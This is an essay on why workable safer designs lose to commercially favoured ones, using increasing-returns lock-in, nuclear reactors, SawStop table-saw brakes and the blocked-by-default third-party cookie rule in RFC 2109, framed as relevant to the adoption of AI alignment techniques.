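# Why workable safer designs lose to commercially favored ones, and what this means for AI alignment techniques

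## How markets and standards choose between designs

Engineers can often build a product in several ways, some safer than others. A table saw can be built with or without a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. A messaging service can encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, or it can keep readable copies on its servers. Manufacturers, buyers, regulators and committees of engineers together determine which design most people use, and they have often chosen a less safe one. Economists have described several mechanisms that produce this result, and these may also govern which safety methods AI companies adopt, since those companies also choose among designs under pressure from customers and rivals.

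A safer design has a lower risk of causing harm or exposing private data than the design that people adopted. Whether a design is safer depends on who is being protected and from what. A heavy car, for example, protects its own passengers in a crash but endangers the people in the other car.

The claim that a safer design lost can describe three different situations. In some cases the design worked at realistic scale and cost little more than its rival, but buyers or manufacturers still passed it over. In others it worked but was slower, more expensive or less capable, so the people who rejected it gave up some safety for something else they wanted. And sometimes nobody ever showed that it worked outside a laboratory. Advocates of a losing design tend to blame neglect, while the winners blame cost, so evidence of how well the design performed has to come before a discussion of incentives.

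An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. Its alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with using it. Researchers have measured this tax for some techniques.

### Harm to outsiders and quality that buyers cannot see

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. *Information Security Economics* compares an insecure computer to a coal fire, because the person who connects the computer to the internet does not bear the full cost, just as someone who burns coal does not bear the full cost of the smoke. Attackers take over thousands of these computers and use them to flood someone else's website with traffic.

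In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson relates an observation by the economist Hal Varian about denial-of-service attacks, in which hijacked computers flood a target with traffic. Computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. The protective software exists and people can afford it, but the people who would have to buy it are not the ones it would protect. Varian proposed making network operators pay for the damage caused by attack traffic from their networks, expecting that they would then press their customers to install the software or supply it themselves.

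Cash machines offer some evidence that changing who is liable for fraud changes how banks behave. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, which gave it a reason to buy security that worked. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and that epidemics of fraud eventually followed. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security than the European ones. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out other differences between their banking systems as the cause, but the spending figures make it hard to argue that American banks simply bought more protection.

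Safety can also lose when the buyer is the one at risk and would gladly pay for it. The economist George Akerlof described how in 1970, using the market for used cars, and Anderson retells the argument with numbers. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price. When buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price drops to $1,000, and the good cars disappear from the market even though some buyers would have paid what they were worth.

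A customer can see a program's price and features but not its security flaws, so a company that spends heavily on removing those flaws has trouble charging for the work.

How well independent certification works depends on who hires the certifier. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for government computers, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, which gave vendors a motive to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them. Failures are likely to turn up in disputed cases, so his experience is better evidence of how the scheme can go wrong than of how often it did.

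### Networks, defaults and published standards

A product has a network effect when its value to one user rises with the number of other users, as with telephones. The effect is less direct for software platforms, where programmers write for the platform with the most customers and customers buy the platform with the most programs. An early lead therefore grows, and releasing a product early can matter more than making it good. Anderson uses this to explain what critics called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and regards it as perfectly rational in such a market.

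Security suffers in this race because it takes time and gets in the way of the outside programmers whom the platform owner most needs to attract. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security support. Windows NT had controls on what each program could access, but most applications ran with full administrator rights, so the controls often made no difference.

Defaults widen that gap. A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing, and many users never open the settings menu, so whoever sets the default chooses for them. A safer option that people must find and switch on will mostly protect those who already know about the danger. For some products, a single gatekeeper, such as a browser or phone maker, sets the default for most users, and explaining why the safer design lost then largely means explaining what that firm did.

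A standards committee can weigh safety in a way that a rushed product team can't, but most standards bodies cannot force anyone to follow the technical specifications they publish. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no such power. A specification can be finished and admired for years while hardly any product implements it.

The equipment people have already installed usually affects the choice of design more than a committee's recommendation does. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another. A line seldom changes its gauge unless connecting lines change too. Economists call this situation lock-in. Switching alone would cost each party more than it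 would gain, even if all of them would gain from switching together. New internet security protocols meet a similar obstacle, since the first networks to install one may get little benefit until others follow.

### A model of increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns when it improves or gets cheaper as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled competition between two such technologies. Buyers arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order, and each chooses design A or design B on arrival and keeps it. Half the buyers are type R and half are type S, and the two types have opposite tastes. Arthur uses letters for how much each type values each design, but the mechanism is easier to follow with numbers.

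| Type of buyer | Value of design A | Value of design B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

At the start every R takes A and every S takes B. Say the first buyer is an R. Design A is now worth 8.1 to the next S, who still prefers B at 10. But suppose that chance sends a run of R buyers. An S will switch to A once

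8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B),

which is to say once A leads by more than 20 adopters. From that moment both types choose A. Each new buyer adds to the lead, and the lead makes A still more attractive to the next one. If B gets more than 20 ahead, the same thing happens in reverse.

Until the lead crosses one of those limits, each new buyer moves it up or down by one, like a running count of heads against tails. The lead is certain to cross one of them eventually. With these numbers, each design has an even chance of winning, and the contest is decided after 441 buyers on average, a tiny part of a market of millions. Knowing every buyer's tastes would not help an observer predict the winner.

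Head starts matter a great deal here. If an outside sponsor places ten units of A before the first ordinary buyer arrives, A's chance of taking the whole market rises from 50 to about 74 percent. If the sponsor places 21, A is certain to take it.

None of this happens when a technology gets worse as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric dams are an example, because builders use the best sites first and later dams have to go on worse ones. In such markets, the leading design becomes less appealing, more buyers choose the other, and the market ends up split about evenly regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

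The two designs in the table are mirror images, so neither would be a bad winner, but a bad winner is easy to construct. Suppose all buyers are alike, and A is worth 10 plus 0.1 per earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 plus 0.3 per earlier adopter. The first buyer takes A. The second does too, because A is now worth 10.1 and B is still worth 8, and so does every later buyer. Once 100 people have bought A, it is worth 20 to the next buyer, but B would be worth 38 if the same 100 had bought it instead. This happens even though every buyer chose the product that was better at the time. In the version he published six years later, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur added that buyers' rational guesses about what later buyers will choose can make the lock-in worse.

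The payoffs in this model include only what the buyer gets. If each unit of A in the table did harm worth 3 to bystanders and B did none, an R buyer would still compare 10 with 8 and choose A, although A would be worth only 7 once that harm was counted. Every choice in the sequence would stay the same, so the harmful design would still have an even chance of taking the entire market.

The effect of charging buyers for A's harm depends on when the charge begins. If a charge of 3 applies from the start, A is worth 7 to an R and 5 to an S, so both types prefer B from the first purchase and B wins outright. If the charge arrives when A is already 100 adopters ahead, it doesn't change the outcome. An S buyer gains 10 from A's greater popularity and loses 2 in taste and 3 to the charge, so A is still better by 5. If A is only 30 ahead when the charge arrives, the two designs are equally likely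 to win. Arthur makes the general point that small taxes and subsidies can't shift a market once it has locked in.

In the model, nobody owns A or B, so nobody cuts prices, files patents, advertises or lobbies, and buyers cannot wait to see what others do. Arthur left out these possibilities on purpose, to keep the mathematics simple. He also notes that two designs can share a market if the benefits of further adoption run out. The model proves that sensible buyers can lock themselves into a worse technology, but it cannot show how often this has happened.

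### The case of nuclear reactors

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) is the best-known attempt to find a large-scale real example. It applies the model to the light-water reactor, the type used in most of the world's nuclear power stations. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues, and a coolant, which carries off the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Others use graphite or heavy water as the moderator, and gas or liquid metal as the coolant.

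Water allows a small core, which suits a submarine. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains that it also causes the design's main weakness. If the cooling water stops flowing, operators can quickly shut down the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still produces enough heat to melt the fuel rods, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The rods' metal casing can also react with hot steam to make hydrogen, which exploded at Fukushima in 2011. A reactor less prone to this accident would be safer for people living nearby.

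Cowan argues that light water won largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. This gave it a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready. Early estimates showed no clear technical reason for the choice. A 1954 comparison that Cowan cites put the cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) for one kind of light-water reactor, 6.8 for the other, 6.5 for a fast breeder reactor and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. According to the comparison, even the widest of these gaps might lie within the margin of error.

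By contrast, *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history the contractor Energetics wrote for the US Department of Energy, found that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in the trials run by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). At the time, the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave up on two rival designs, organic-cooled reactors in 1963 and sodium-graphite reactors in 1964, the latter after equipment failures at its demonstration plant in Hallam, Nebraska. Among the other rivals, heavy-water projects ran late, and the Fermi fast breeder near Detroit suffered a core meltdown in 1966.

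These findings conflict with Cowan less than they seem to. Light-water prototypes were running by 1953, before the AEC opened its demonstration programme in 1955. The trials therefore compared reactors with very different amounts of engineering behind them, and a head start would make one type look more reliable than the rest. The trials do rule out the simpler explanation that the AEC had a better reactor working and ignored it.

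A bigger difficulty for the lock-in account is that light-water reactors did not get cheaper as utilities built more of them. By Gillespie and colleagues' figures, the real construction cost of a plant begun in 1974 or 1975 was 440 percent higher than that of one begun in 1966 or 1967. Cowan cites an estimate that finishing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and finishing the second cut it by another 4. Both could be true if larger plants, delays and new safety rules added more to costs than experience saved. But the utilities could hardly have been responding to falling costs, because they ordered before they had any costs to look at. General Electric and Westinghouse offered plants at a fixed price from 1963 and took heavy losses on them. About 45 utilities had ordered or built reactors before the first fully privately financed one came online in late 1969. The belief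 that light water would keep improving seems to have driven adoption, rather than actual improvement as in the model.

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what a plant's owner would owe after an accident and left the federal government to pay above the cap. General Electric and Westinghouse had both told Congress that they were unwilling to sell reactors without such protection. "We cannot risk the financial stability of our company", a Westinghouse vice president testified. Gillespie and colleagues, using the lowest of several widely differing estimates, value the protection at about $14 billion up to 2005, in 2010 dollars. That is slightly more than the $12.7 billion that the AEC is known to have spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. The cap reduced what a utility could save by choosing a reactor less likely to have a very bad accident, though it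 did not favour light-water reactors in particular.

It is doubtful that any rival reactor design was both workable and safer. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015), an opinion article by a chemist who worked at Los Alamos, describes the experiments on alternative designs up to the 1960s as "barely proof of concept". Sodium, the coolant in several of them, reacts strongly with water. On the American evidence, then, nobody had shown that the alternatives worked, at least not at the size of a power station. Britain built a full fleet of gas-cooled reactors, a decision that critics rank among the worst a British government has made. Yet Cowan noted in 1990 that these reactors had looked more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. This shows that a rival could run well at full scale, but not that it was safer.

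### How often does the worse design lock in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that harmful lock-in exists mostly in theory. *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995) separates three claims that people conflate when they say that history determined a technology. The first is that history shaped the outcome without making it worse. The second is that the outcome looks regrettable in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time. The third is that people could have known better and had a workable way to reach a better outcome, but failed to take it. Only the third describes an error that anyone could have corrected, and the paper concludes that the case for it rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) reported that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets.

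The objection has force. If a better design is available, someone can make money by buying the rights to it, giving away the first few thousand units, and charging for it once it is widely used. Arthur's model excludes these strategies. Some of the favourite examples are also weaker than they look. Arthur cites the QWERTY keyboard, laid out in 1873 to stop typewriter keys from jamming, and a rival layout reported to be 35 percent faster, but economists still dispute that history.

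Defenders of the lock-in theory can answer that the test is close to impossible to pass. Arthur points out that under increasing returns, a design's superiority is partly a result of its adoption. Because only the winner has had decades of improvement, a comparison of the two designs as they stand will nearly always favour it, and the evidence that would show a mistake never comes to exist. This is a fair reply, but it also means that nobody can show the loser would have been better.

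Margolis and Liebowitz also limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known outside them. Reactors were hardly sold in a private market, since a navy paid for the first ones, a government agency ran the trials, and Congress capped the damages. A safer design can also lose without lock-in. In the example with 3 worth of harm to bystanders, an R buyer chooses the harmful design even if popularity adds nothing to its value. The lemons argument and the cash machine example don't depend on increasing returns either. An entrepreneur who might rescue an underrated product has no customers to charge when the benefit goes to strangers.

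The 1954 cost estimates for the reactor designs were so close that a mistake on cost, if there was one, seems visible only in hindsight. But people knew about a safety risk at the time and could have acted on it. By the mid-1960s, engineers thought the most damaging possible accident was a broken pipe and the loss of cooling water, and the national laboratories were planning a facility in Idaho to test it. Starting in about 1968, according to Rofer, the AEC's head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, put the division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder reactor. The laboratories' research on other designs ended, and their safety research on the light-water reactors that utilities were already building ended soon after. Rofer thinks the lost work might have prevented both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but nobody can now check this.

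## Table saws that stop when they touch skin

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a slot in a flat table, and the operator pushes the wood into it by hand. Since 2004 an Oregon company, SawStop, has sold saws that stop the blade when it touches skin. This design works and anyone can buy it, whereas nobody had shown that the alternative reactors were both workable and safer. Yet of the 23 firms that supplied table saws to the American market in 2023, only SawStop offered such a device at a price an ordinary workshop might pay. In 2025 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which had twice proposed requiring the technology, dropped the idea.

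Harm to outsiders explains little here, because most of the harm falls on the person using the saw. Buyers' inability to see quality also explains little, because SawStop advertises the brake heavily through its name and price.

### How the brake works

The saw carries a small electrical signal on its blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood does, so a touch changes the signal and triggers a brake, as ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* explains. A metal pawl jams into the teeth and stops the blade within milliseconds. The blade's momentum then pulls it below the table. The stop ruins the blade, so the owner has to replace both it and the brake cartridge.

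The CPSC's second proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), reports tests in which engineers pushed a rubber probe into a spinning blade at one metre per second. The probe was wired to a circuit that imitates the human body. In 11 runs, the SawStop blade cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep. The probe was moving a millimetre every millisecond, so the blade must have stopped cutting within about three milliseconds. UL, which publishes the voluntary safety standards for American power tools, sets the boundary between a simple cut and a complicated one at 4 millimetres.

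Ordinary saws do much worse damage. American emergency departments treated an estimated 26,500 blade injuries in 2017, nearly all to fingers. About 61 percent were cuts, 21 percent fractures and 11 percent amputations. SawStop's own records list more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury.

Even with the brake, the blade cuts deeper the faster the hand is moving, and above one metre per second the injury may need surgery. The CPSC thinks hands seldom move that fast, but its figure for typical speeds came from Stephen Gass, SawStop's founder. The brake also doesn't protect the operator from wood thrown back by the blade, and users have to switch it off to cut metal or very wet wood.

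### The petition and the industry's alternative

Gass, a patent attorney, invented the system in 1999. SawStop offered to license it to the established manufacturers for a royalty of 8 percent, but they rejected the terms. The royalty was on the wholesale price according to the CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019), but on the retail price according to the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, which gives the manufacturers' side. In April 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection on all table saws, and in 2004 SawStop began selling its own saws.

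The CPSC voted to grant the petition on July 11, 2006. Four days later it lost its quorum, and it did not formally open a rulemaking until October 2011.

By then the industry had adopted a different remedy, the modular guard. Older saws had a one-piece guard, and a user who removed it to cut a groove also lost the parts that stop wood from being thrown back. With a modular guard, the user can take off the cover and leave the riving knife, a curved plate that sits behind the blade and keeps the two halves of the cut wood from pinching it. UL's voluntary standard required modular guards from January 2010.

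Injuries did not fall after that. The CPSC estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, and it found no significant trend in amputations or in injuries per saw. The Power Tool Institute, using earlier data as well, finds a 9 percent drop between 2002–2006 and 2016–2021.

A CPSC study of injuries in 2017, by contrast, found about 61 injuries per 10,000 saws with the old guard and 8 per 10,000 with the new modular guard. More than half the saws in use had modular guards by then, so if those rates were right, the change should have cut injuries roughly in half. CPSC staff admitted that they could not explain why the findings conflicted. Buyers of newer saws may be more careful, and investigators could not identify the guard in a fifth of the injuries. The study also found that the guard was off in 22 of the 25 injuries on saws known to have come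 with a modular one, about the same proportion as with the old type. That helps explain why people still get hurt, but without data on how often uninjured users remove their guards, it shows little about how well the guards work.

UL also asked its standards panel whether to require skin-sensing brakes. The panel voted against the requirement 14 to 7 in 2015 and 12 to 5 in 2016. Manufacturers objected to the requirement and thought it wasn't developed enough.

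### How the CPSC estimated the benefits

The CPSC proposed a rule in May 2017 and a revised one in November 2023. Both would have limited a table saw's cut to 3.5 millimetres in a probe approaching at one metre per second. That is UL's 4-millimetre limit minus half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin. Both rules would have let manufacturers choose how to meet the limit.

In the second proposal, the CPSC started with the 2017 emergency department figure and used a statistical model to add 22,675 injuries treated elsewhere, mostly in doctors' offices. The CPSC said the rule would prevent or make less severe all 49,176 of the resulting injuries a year. But that total covers all saws, so the rule could not have affected nearly that many injuries until people had replaced their old saws, some of which last for decades.

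The CPSC put the cost of these injuries at $3.97 billion a year, or about $80,650 each. Amputations make up 9 percent of the injuries but 55 percent of the cost. Medical bills and lost work account for 31 percent of the total. The other 69 percent is pain and suffering, which the agency valued using jury awards in product liability cases.

To estimate the benefit per saw, the CPSC divided the annual injury costs for each type of saw by the number in use, then added up the yearly amounts over the saw's expected life, discounting future years at 3 percent. It assumed the technology would eliminate 90 percent of these injury costs.

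| Type of saw | Expected life | Injury cost per saw | Benefit at 90 percent | Cost of the rule per saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (portable) | 10 years | $3,503 | $3,153 | $338 to $1,210 |
| Contractor | 17 years | $5,750 | $5,175 | $531 to $1,376 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | 24 years | $12,865 | $11,579 | $576 to $1,276 |

The last column combines the costs of manufacturing and replacement parts with the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw. For bench saws, the low estimate of manufacturing cost, $193, is SawStop's prediction adjusted for inflation. The high estimate, $651, is the midpoint of a range from the Power Tool Institute.

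The CPSC used these numbers to calculate a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion for each year's sales. But its final table uses the full injury cost instead of the 90 percent figure. Correcting this lowers the range to about $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion, which is still large.

The CPSC's assumption that modular guards have no effect matters much more. If the 2017 study was right, the guards had already prevented most of the injuries on new saws, and the agency conceded that the net benefit might then be slightly negative. The Power Tool Institute cites an outside review that found a net loss of $388 million a year. Neither figure deserves much trust until someone explains why the study and the injury counts disagree.

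### Price, false triggers and lawsuits

Price is the manufacturers' strongest objection. Bench saws make up about 79 percent of sales, and the Power Tool Institute puts their median price at about $250. SawStop's smallest saw costs about $900, while similar saws without the brake cost $150 to $400. The CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. Some people priced out might use something more dangerous, such as a handheld circular saw mounted upside down.

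The parts are cheap. SawStop estimated in 2012 that they added about $58 to the cost of each saw, and another firm said $74. The rest of the increase comes from redesigning the saw, retooling the factory and strengthening light frames to withstand the sudden stop, and estimates of these costs vary widely. The Power Tool Institute expected $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer, whereas Gass said SawStop had spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw. The institute asks why SawStop has never sold a cheap saw if the brake is so cheap to add. That is a good question, but SawStop has almost no competition in these saws, so it has little reason to cut its prices.

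False triggers are a nuisance, since damp wood or static electricity can set off the brake and each firing costs the owner a cartridge and usually a blade. The institute's claim that this happens more than once a year per saw looks wrong. The CPSC used SawStop's cartridge sales to estimate once every nine years. The institute itself, in its comments on the 2017 proposal, put replacement parts at about $36 a year, which at the prices it quotes would mean one firing every four to six years.

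The institute also argues that the brake makes people careless. It calculates from SawStop's data that SawStop users are nearly five times as likely to touch the blade as users of other saws. Some of that gap could reflect heavier use, because people who buy an expensive saw may run it for more hours.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to document. In a statement attached to the CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. suggested that companies avoided selling safer saws because people injured on their other models could then sue. This is his inference, and the manufacturers do not list it among their reasons. Fear of lawsuits could explain why no company wanted to go first, but it does less to explain why they opposed a rule that would have applied to all of them, unless they expected the rule to be used against them in lawsuits over the millions of saws already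 sold.

### Patents and the Bosch Reaxx

SawStop held about 100 patents on the technology. Several manufacturers, including Bosch and Stanley Black & Decker, had formed a joint venture to develop an alternative. The Power Tool Institute says that this alternative reacts faster than SawStop's brake and costs less to reset, but that selling it would invite a patent suit costing each side at least $7 million to $10 million.

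Bosch took the risk with its Reaxx saw, which also sensed skin electrically but used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table. This left the blade intact, and each $100 cartridge could fire twice. In the CPSC's tests, the saw cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into the probe, a result about as good as SawStop's.

In July 2015, SawStop filed a complaint against Bosch with the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. According to the commission's *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (2019), SawStop asserted six patents and withdrew two, and the judge found that Bosch had infringed two of the remaining four. In January 2017 the commission barred the Reaxx from import and sale, after considering the public interest, as the law required, and deciding that it was not a reason to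 withhold the ban. SawStop told Woodshop News, in *ITC halts import of Bosch Reaxx*, "We have defended our innovation, our hard work, and our investments".

Four months later the CPSC proposed requiring such technology. The proposed rule didn't specify a method, but SawStop's only competitor among affordable saws had just been shut out of the market. The Power Tool Institute argued that if nobody could get around SawStop's patents, a performance standard would in effect require manufacturers to use its design. SawStop could then charge what it liked or refuse to license the design at all.

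SawStop did little to answer this. Gass had said in a court filing, "In recent years, we have declined various offers to license our technology." When UL asked in 2014 which patents its proposed standard would require, SawStop said only that it reserved its rights. UL's policy requires participants, but not outsiders, to license essential patents on fair terms. The German company TTS bought SawStop in July 2017. It told CPSC staff that it was open to licensing if a rule came, but that the terms were "no longer a simple matter".

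After the 2023 proposal, SawStop promised in an announcement carried by Industry Today to give one patent to the public once a rule took effect. The institute replied that many other patents remained, some lasting into the 2030s. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, a maker of industrial saws whose system the CPSC had cited as evidence that alternatives existed.

### How much was SawStop's own doing?

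Manufacturers had turned the technology down long before SawStop took Bosch to the trade commission, and patents cannot fully explain their reluctance. Bosch obtained a licence in 2018 but had not brought the Reaxx back to the American market by 2023. The licence terms are secret and may have been unattractive. But the CPSC estimates that manufacturing the technology would add $193 to $651 to the cost of a bench saw, even without royalties. A $250 saw with a brake would therefore not have been possible, at least at first, even if the patents had been free.

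SawStop also accused the manufacturers of conspiring against it, in an antitrust suit filed in 2014. The manufacturers won without a trial.

The patents probably did more damage to the proposed rule than to voluntary adoption. CPSC staff estimated royalties under a mandate at $30 million to $35 million a year, less than 1 percent of their figure for the annual cost of injuries. If that figure was anywhere near right, the public would have come out ahead even after paying SawStop in full. But nothing held SawStop to that price, and the CPSC has no power to license patents or control prices. A binding offer to license every necessary patent on fixed terms would have removed this objection. Only SawStop could make such an offer, and it offered only one patent.

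This gave opponents on the commission their best argument. Peter Feldman cast the only vote against the 2023 proposal, warning that it could create a monopoly. By August 2025 he was acting chairman. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* recounts the preceding dispute over the removal of commissioners, which had reached the Supreme Court. On August 20 the CPSC (2025) announced that it was withdrawing the table saw rule and several others. In a statement covering all of them, Feldman objected to rules that raise costs, reduce competition or favour foreign companies. The CPSC formally withdrew the table saw rule on September 29, and any future attempt would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025).

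The 3–1 vote in 2023 suggests that a commission with different members might well have passed the rule despite the patents. Delay also hurt the rule, since that vote came more than 20 years after the petition. As the remaining patents expire, other manufacturers will be free to copy the brake. If they still leave it off their cheaper saws, that will be good evidence that price was the main obstacle to voluntary adoption.

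## The standard that would have blocked third-party cookies

The IETF has never been able to force browser makers to adopt a design, a power the CPSC had over table saw manufacturers but ultimately did not use to require brakes. In February 1997 the IETF published a standard under which browsers would refuse third-party cookies unless the user chose to allow them. These cookies are identifiers that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the two leading browsers, left third-party cookies switched on.

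The rejected design was safer for web users because it would have made it harder for companies they had never dealt with to keep a record of what they read.

### How a cookie works

A browser fetches a page by sending a request to a server. The protocol they use, HTTP, doesn't connect one request with the next, so a shop's server can't link a request for the checkout page to the one that put a lamp in the basket a minute earlier.

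Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, solved this problem in June 1994 with the cookie. A cookie is a short piece of text, such as a customer number, that the server sends with the page. The browser stores it and attaches it to every later request to the same server, which can then look the number up in its own records. Montulli also considered giving each browser a single number that every site could see, but rejected the idea because it would have made tracking easy. With cookies, each site issues its own number, and only that site or a related one gets it back.

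The weakness in this protection is that a web page usually includes material from other servers. An advertising network can use it as follows:

1. A reader opens an article on a newspaper's site. The page contains an instruction to load an advertisement from the network's server.
2. The browser requests the advertisement. The request normally includes the address of the article.
3. The network's server sends the advertisement with a cookie, say 8cfe3. This is a third-party cookie, because it comes from a site other than the one the reader is visiting.
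4. A week later, the reader opens a page about diabetes drugs on a health site that uses the same network. The browser requests another advertisement, and sends 8cfe3 along with the address of the health page.

The network now knows that the same browser opened both pages. If it supplies advertisements to thousands of sites, it can build a long list of what that browser's owner reads. The list has no name on it unless the reader registers with one of those sites and the site passes the name to the network.

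The value 8cfe3 comes from a real cookie. John Pettitt, an executive at the software company CyberSource, posted it to a security mailing list in 1996 after seeing an advertisement from the network DoubleClick. The cookie was set to expire in November 1999.

### The rule in RFC 2109

Netscape included cookies in the first public version of its browser in the autumn of 1994, before any standards body had discussed them. In December 1995 the IETF's HTTP working group asked a small sub-group, which included Montulli and was led by David Kristol of Bell Laboratories, to write a standard. Kristol had proposed a simpler mechanism, but the sub-group soon set it aside because so many people already had Netscape's browser. His version would not have prevented third-party tracking either, but its rejection shows how little freedom the sub-group had from the start.

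That same month, the Dutch computer scientist Koen Holtman warned that companies could use cookies to track people across a network of sites. "Someone is bound to try this trick", he wrote, according to a history of the cookie in the Taipei Times (2001). Holtman inferred this from the design alone. The sub-group was only dimly aware of advertising networks, and DoubleClick, incorporated in January 1996, did not come up in its discussions until June. Holtman convinced his colleagues that Europeans in particular would object, since a European Union directive of October 1995 called for informed consent before anyone collected personal data. The February 1996 draft contained a rule against third-party cookies.

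A year later the rule appeared in the finished standard, RFC 2109 (the IETF calls its published documents "requests for comments", or RFCs). *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997) calls a request "unverifiable" if the user has no chance to review its address first, as when a browser loads an image automatically. The browser could use cookies in such a request only if the page itself had already exchanged a cookie covering the same domain. Browser makers could offer a way around this restriction "so long as these override options default to 'off'". The wording was stricter than the group intended, because it could also block cookies that came with a site's own images, and the group later corrected it.

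Advertisements would still have loaded under the standard. The rule was also not hard to build. Netscape added an option to accept cookies only from the server that supplied the page. Linux Today's *Netscape Communicator JavaScript used to bypass cookie settings* says this option silently rejected cookies like DoubleClick's until a flaw in later versions let some through. The leading browser therefore already had a working version of the safer design, but users had to find it and turn it on.

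### The advertisers' case

On March 13, 1997, Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick asked the working group to change the rule. Merriman (1997) argued that blocking third-party cookies by default was practically the same as banning them, because 99 percent of people would see no reason to change the setting. Advertising networks used cookies to count how many people saw an advertisement, limit how often each person saw it, and match advertisements to people's interests. The largest websites could still do this on their own pages with their own cookies, but networks serving small sites could not, and Merriman doubted they would survive the competition.

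Steve Madere of Deja News, whose message Hardie (1997) quotes, added that advertising would pay for most of the useful services on the web. Advertisers needed to know how many people they had reached, but not who those people were.

Kristol thought the advertisers were confusing a threat to one business model with a threat to advertising. He was right that advertising could have continued. Without third-party cookies, a network could still have chosen advertisements by the subject of the page, though it would have known less about the reader. But besides their profiles of people's interests, the networks stood to lose the ability to count viewers across sites and to limit how often each person saw the same advertisement. Merriman did not estimate how much money any of this was worth.

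Microsoft's Yaron Goland (1997) predicted that networks would get around the rule by giving websites a program to relay requests through the sites' own servers. Small sites would then pay about twice as much per transaction, and users would have no more privacy than before. This prediction overstates how easy the workaround would have been. A cookie relayed through the newspaper's server would belong to the newspaper, and the health site would issue a different one. The network would need another way to tell that both cookies came from the same browser. Internet addresses were unreliable for this, since many users shared an address and others got a new one each time they connected.

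Behlendorf (1997), a web developer who had started the original discussion of session tracking two years earlier, also doubted that cookies determined whether a company could put someone in a database. Holtman replied that the rule was meant only to remove behaviour that users would not expect, not to increase privacy on the web.

Hedlund (1997), the sub-group's notetaker, replied that DoubleClick had built its business on a loophole that the group had always meant to close, and called the request to change the standard "deplorable". Advertisers lobbied against the rule, but in April a coalition of consumer, civil liberties and education groups also lobbied the IETF, writing a letter in support of it (EPIC, *Net Users Urge Standards Group to Protect Privacy*, 1997). The coalition sent copies to the heads of Microsoft and Netscape, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the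 American consumer protection agency. Most of the working group also supported the rule, and it survived.

### Deadlock and RFC 2965

RFC 2109 also had a technical fault. It added new fields to the line of text that carries a cookie, which older browsers handled differently. Netscape's browser treated the first item on the line as the cookie. Microsoft's used the last item it didn't recognise, so in one test it sent back an expiry setting instead of the customer's data. Microsoft had 20 to 30 percent of the market by then, so the group could not ignore the problem.

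Its eventual solution was to put the new kind of cookie on a separate line. During the changeover, however, a website would have to send both kinds, adding overhead for little benefit. Browser makers and websites each had little reason to adopt the new kind before the other did. The theory of lock-in predicts this difficulty, but it affected only the new format. Blocking third-party cookies required no new format, as Netscape's option had shown.

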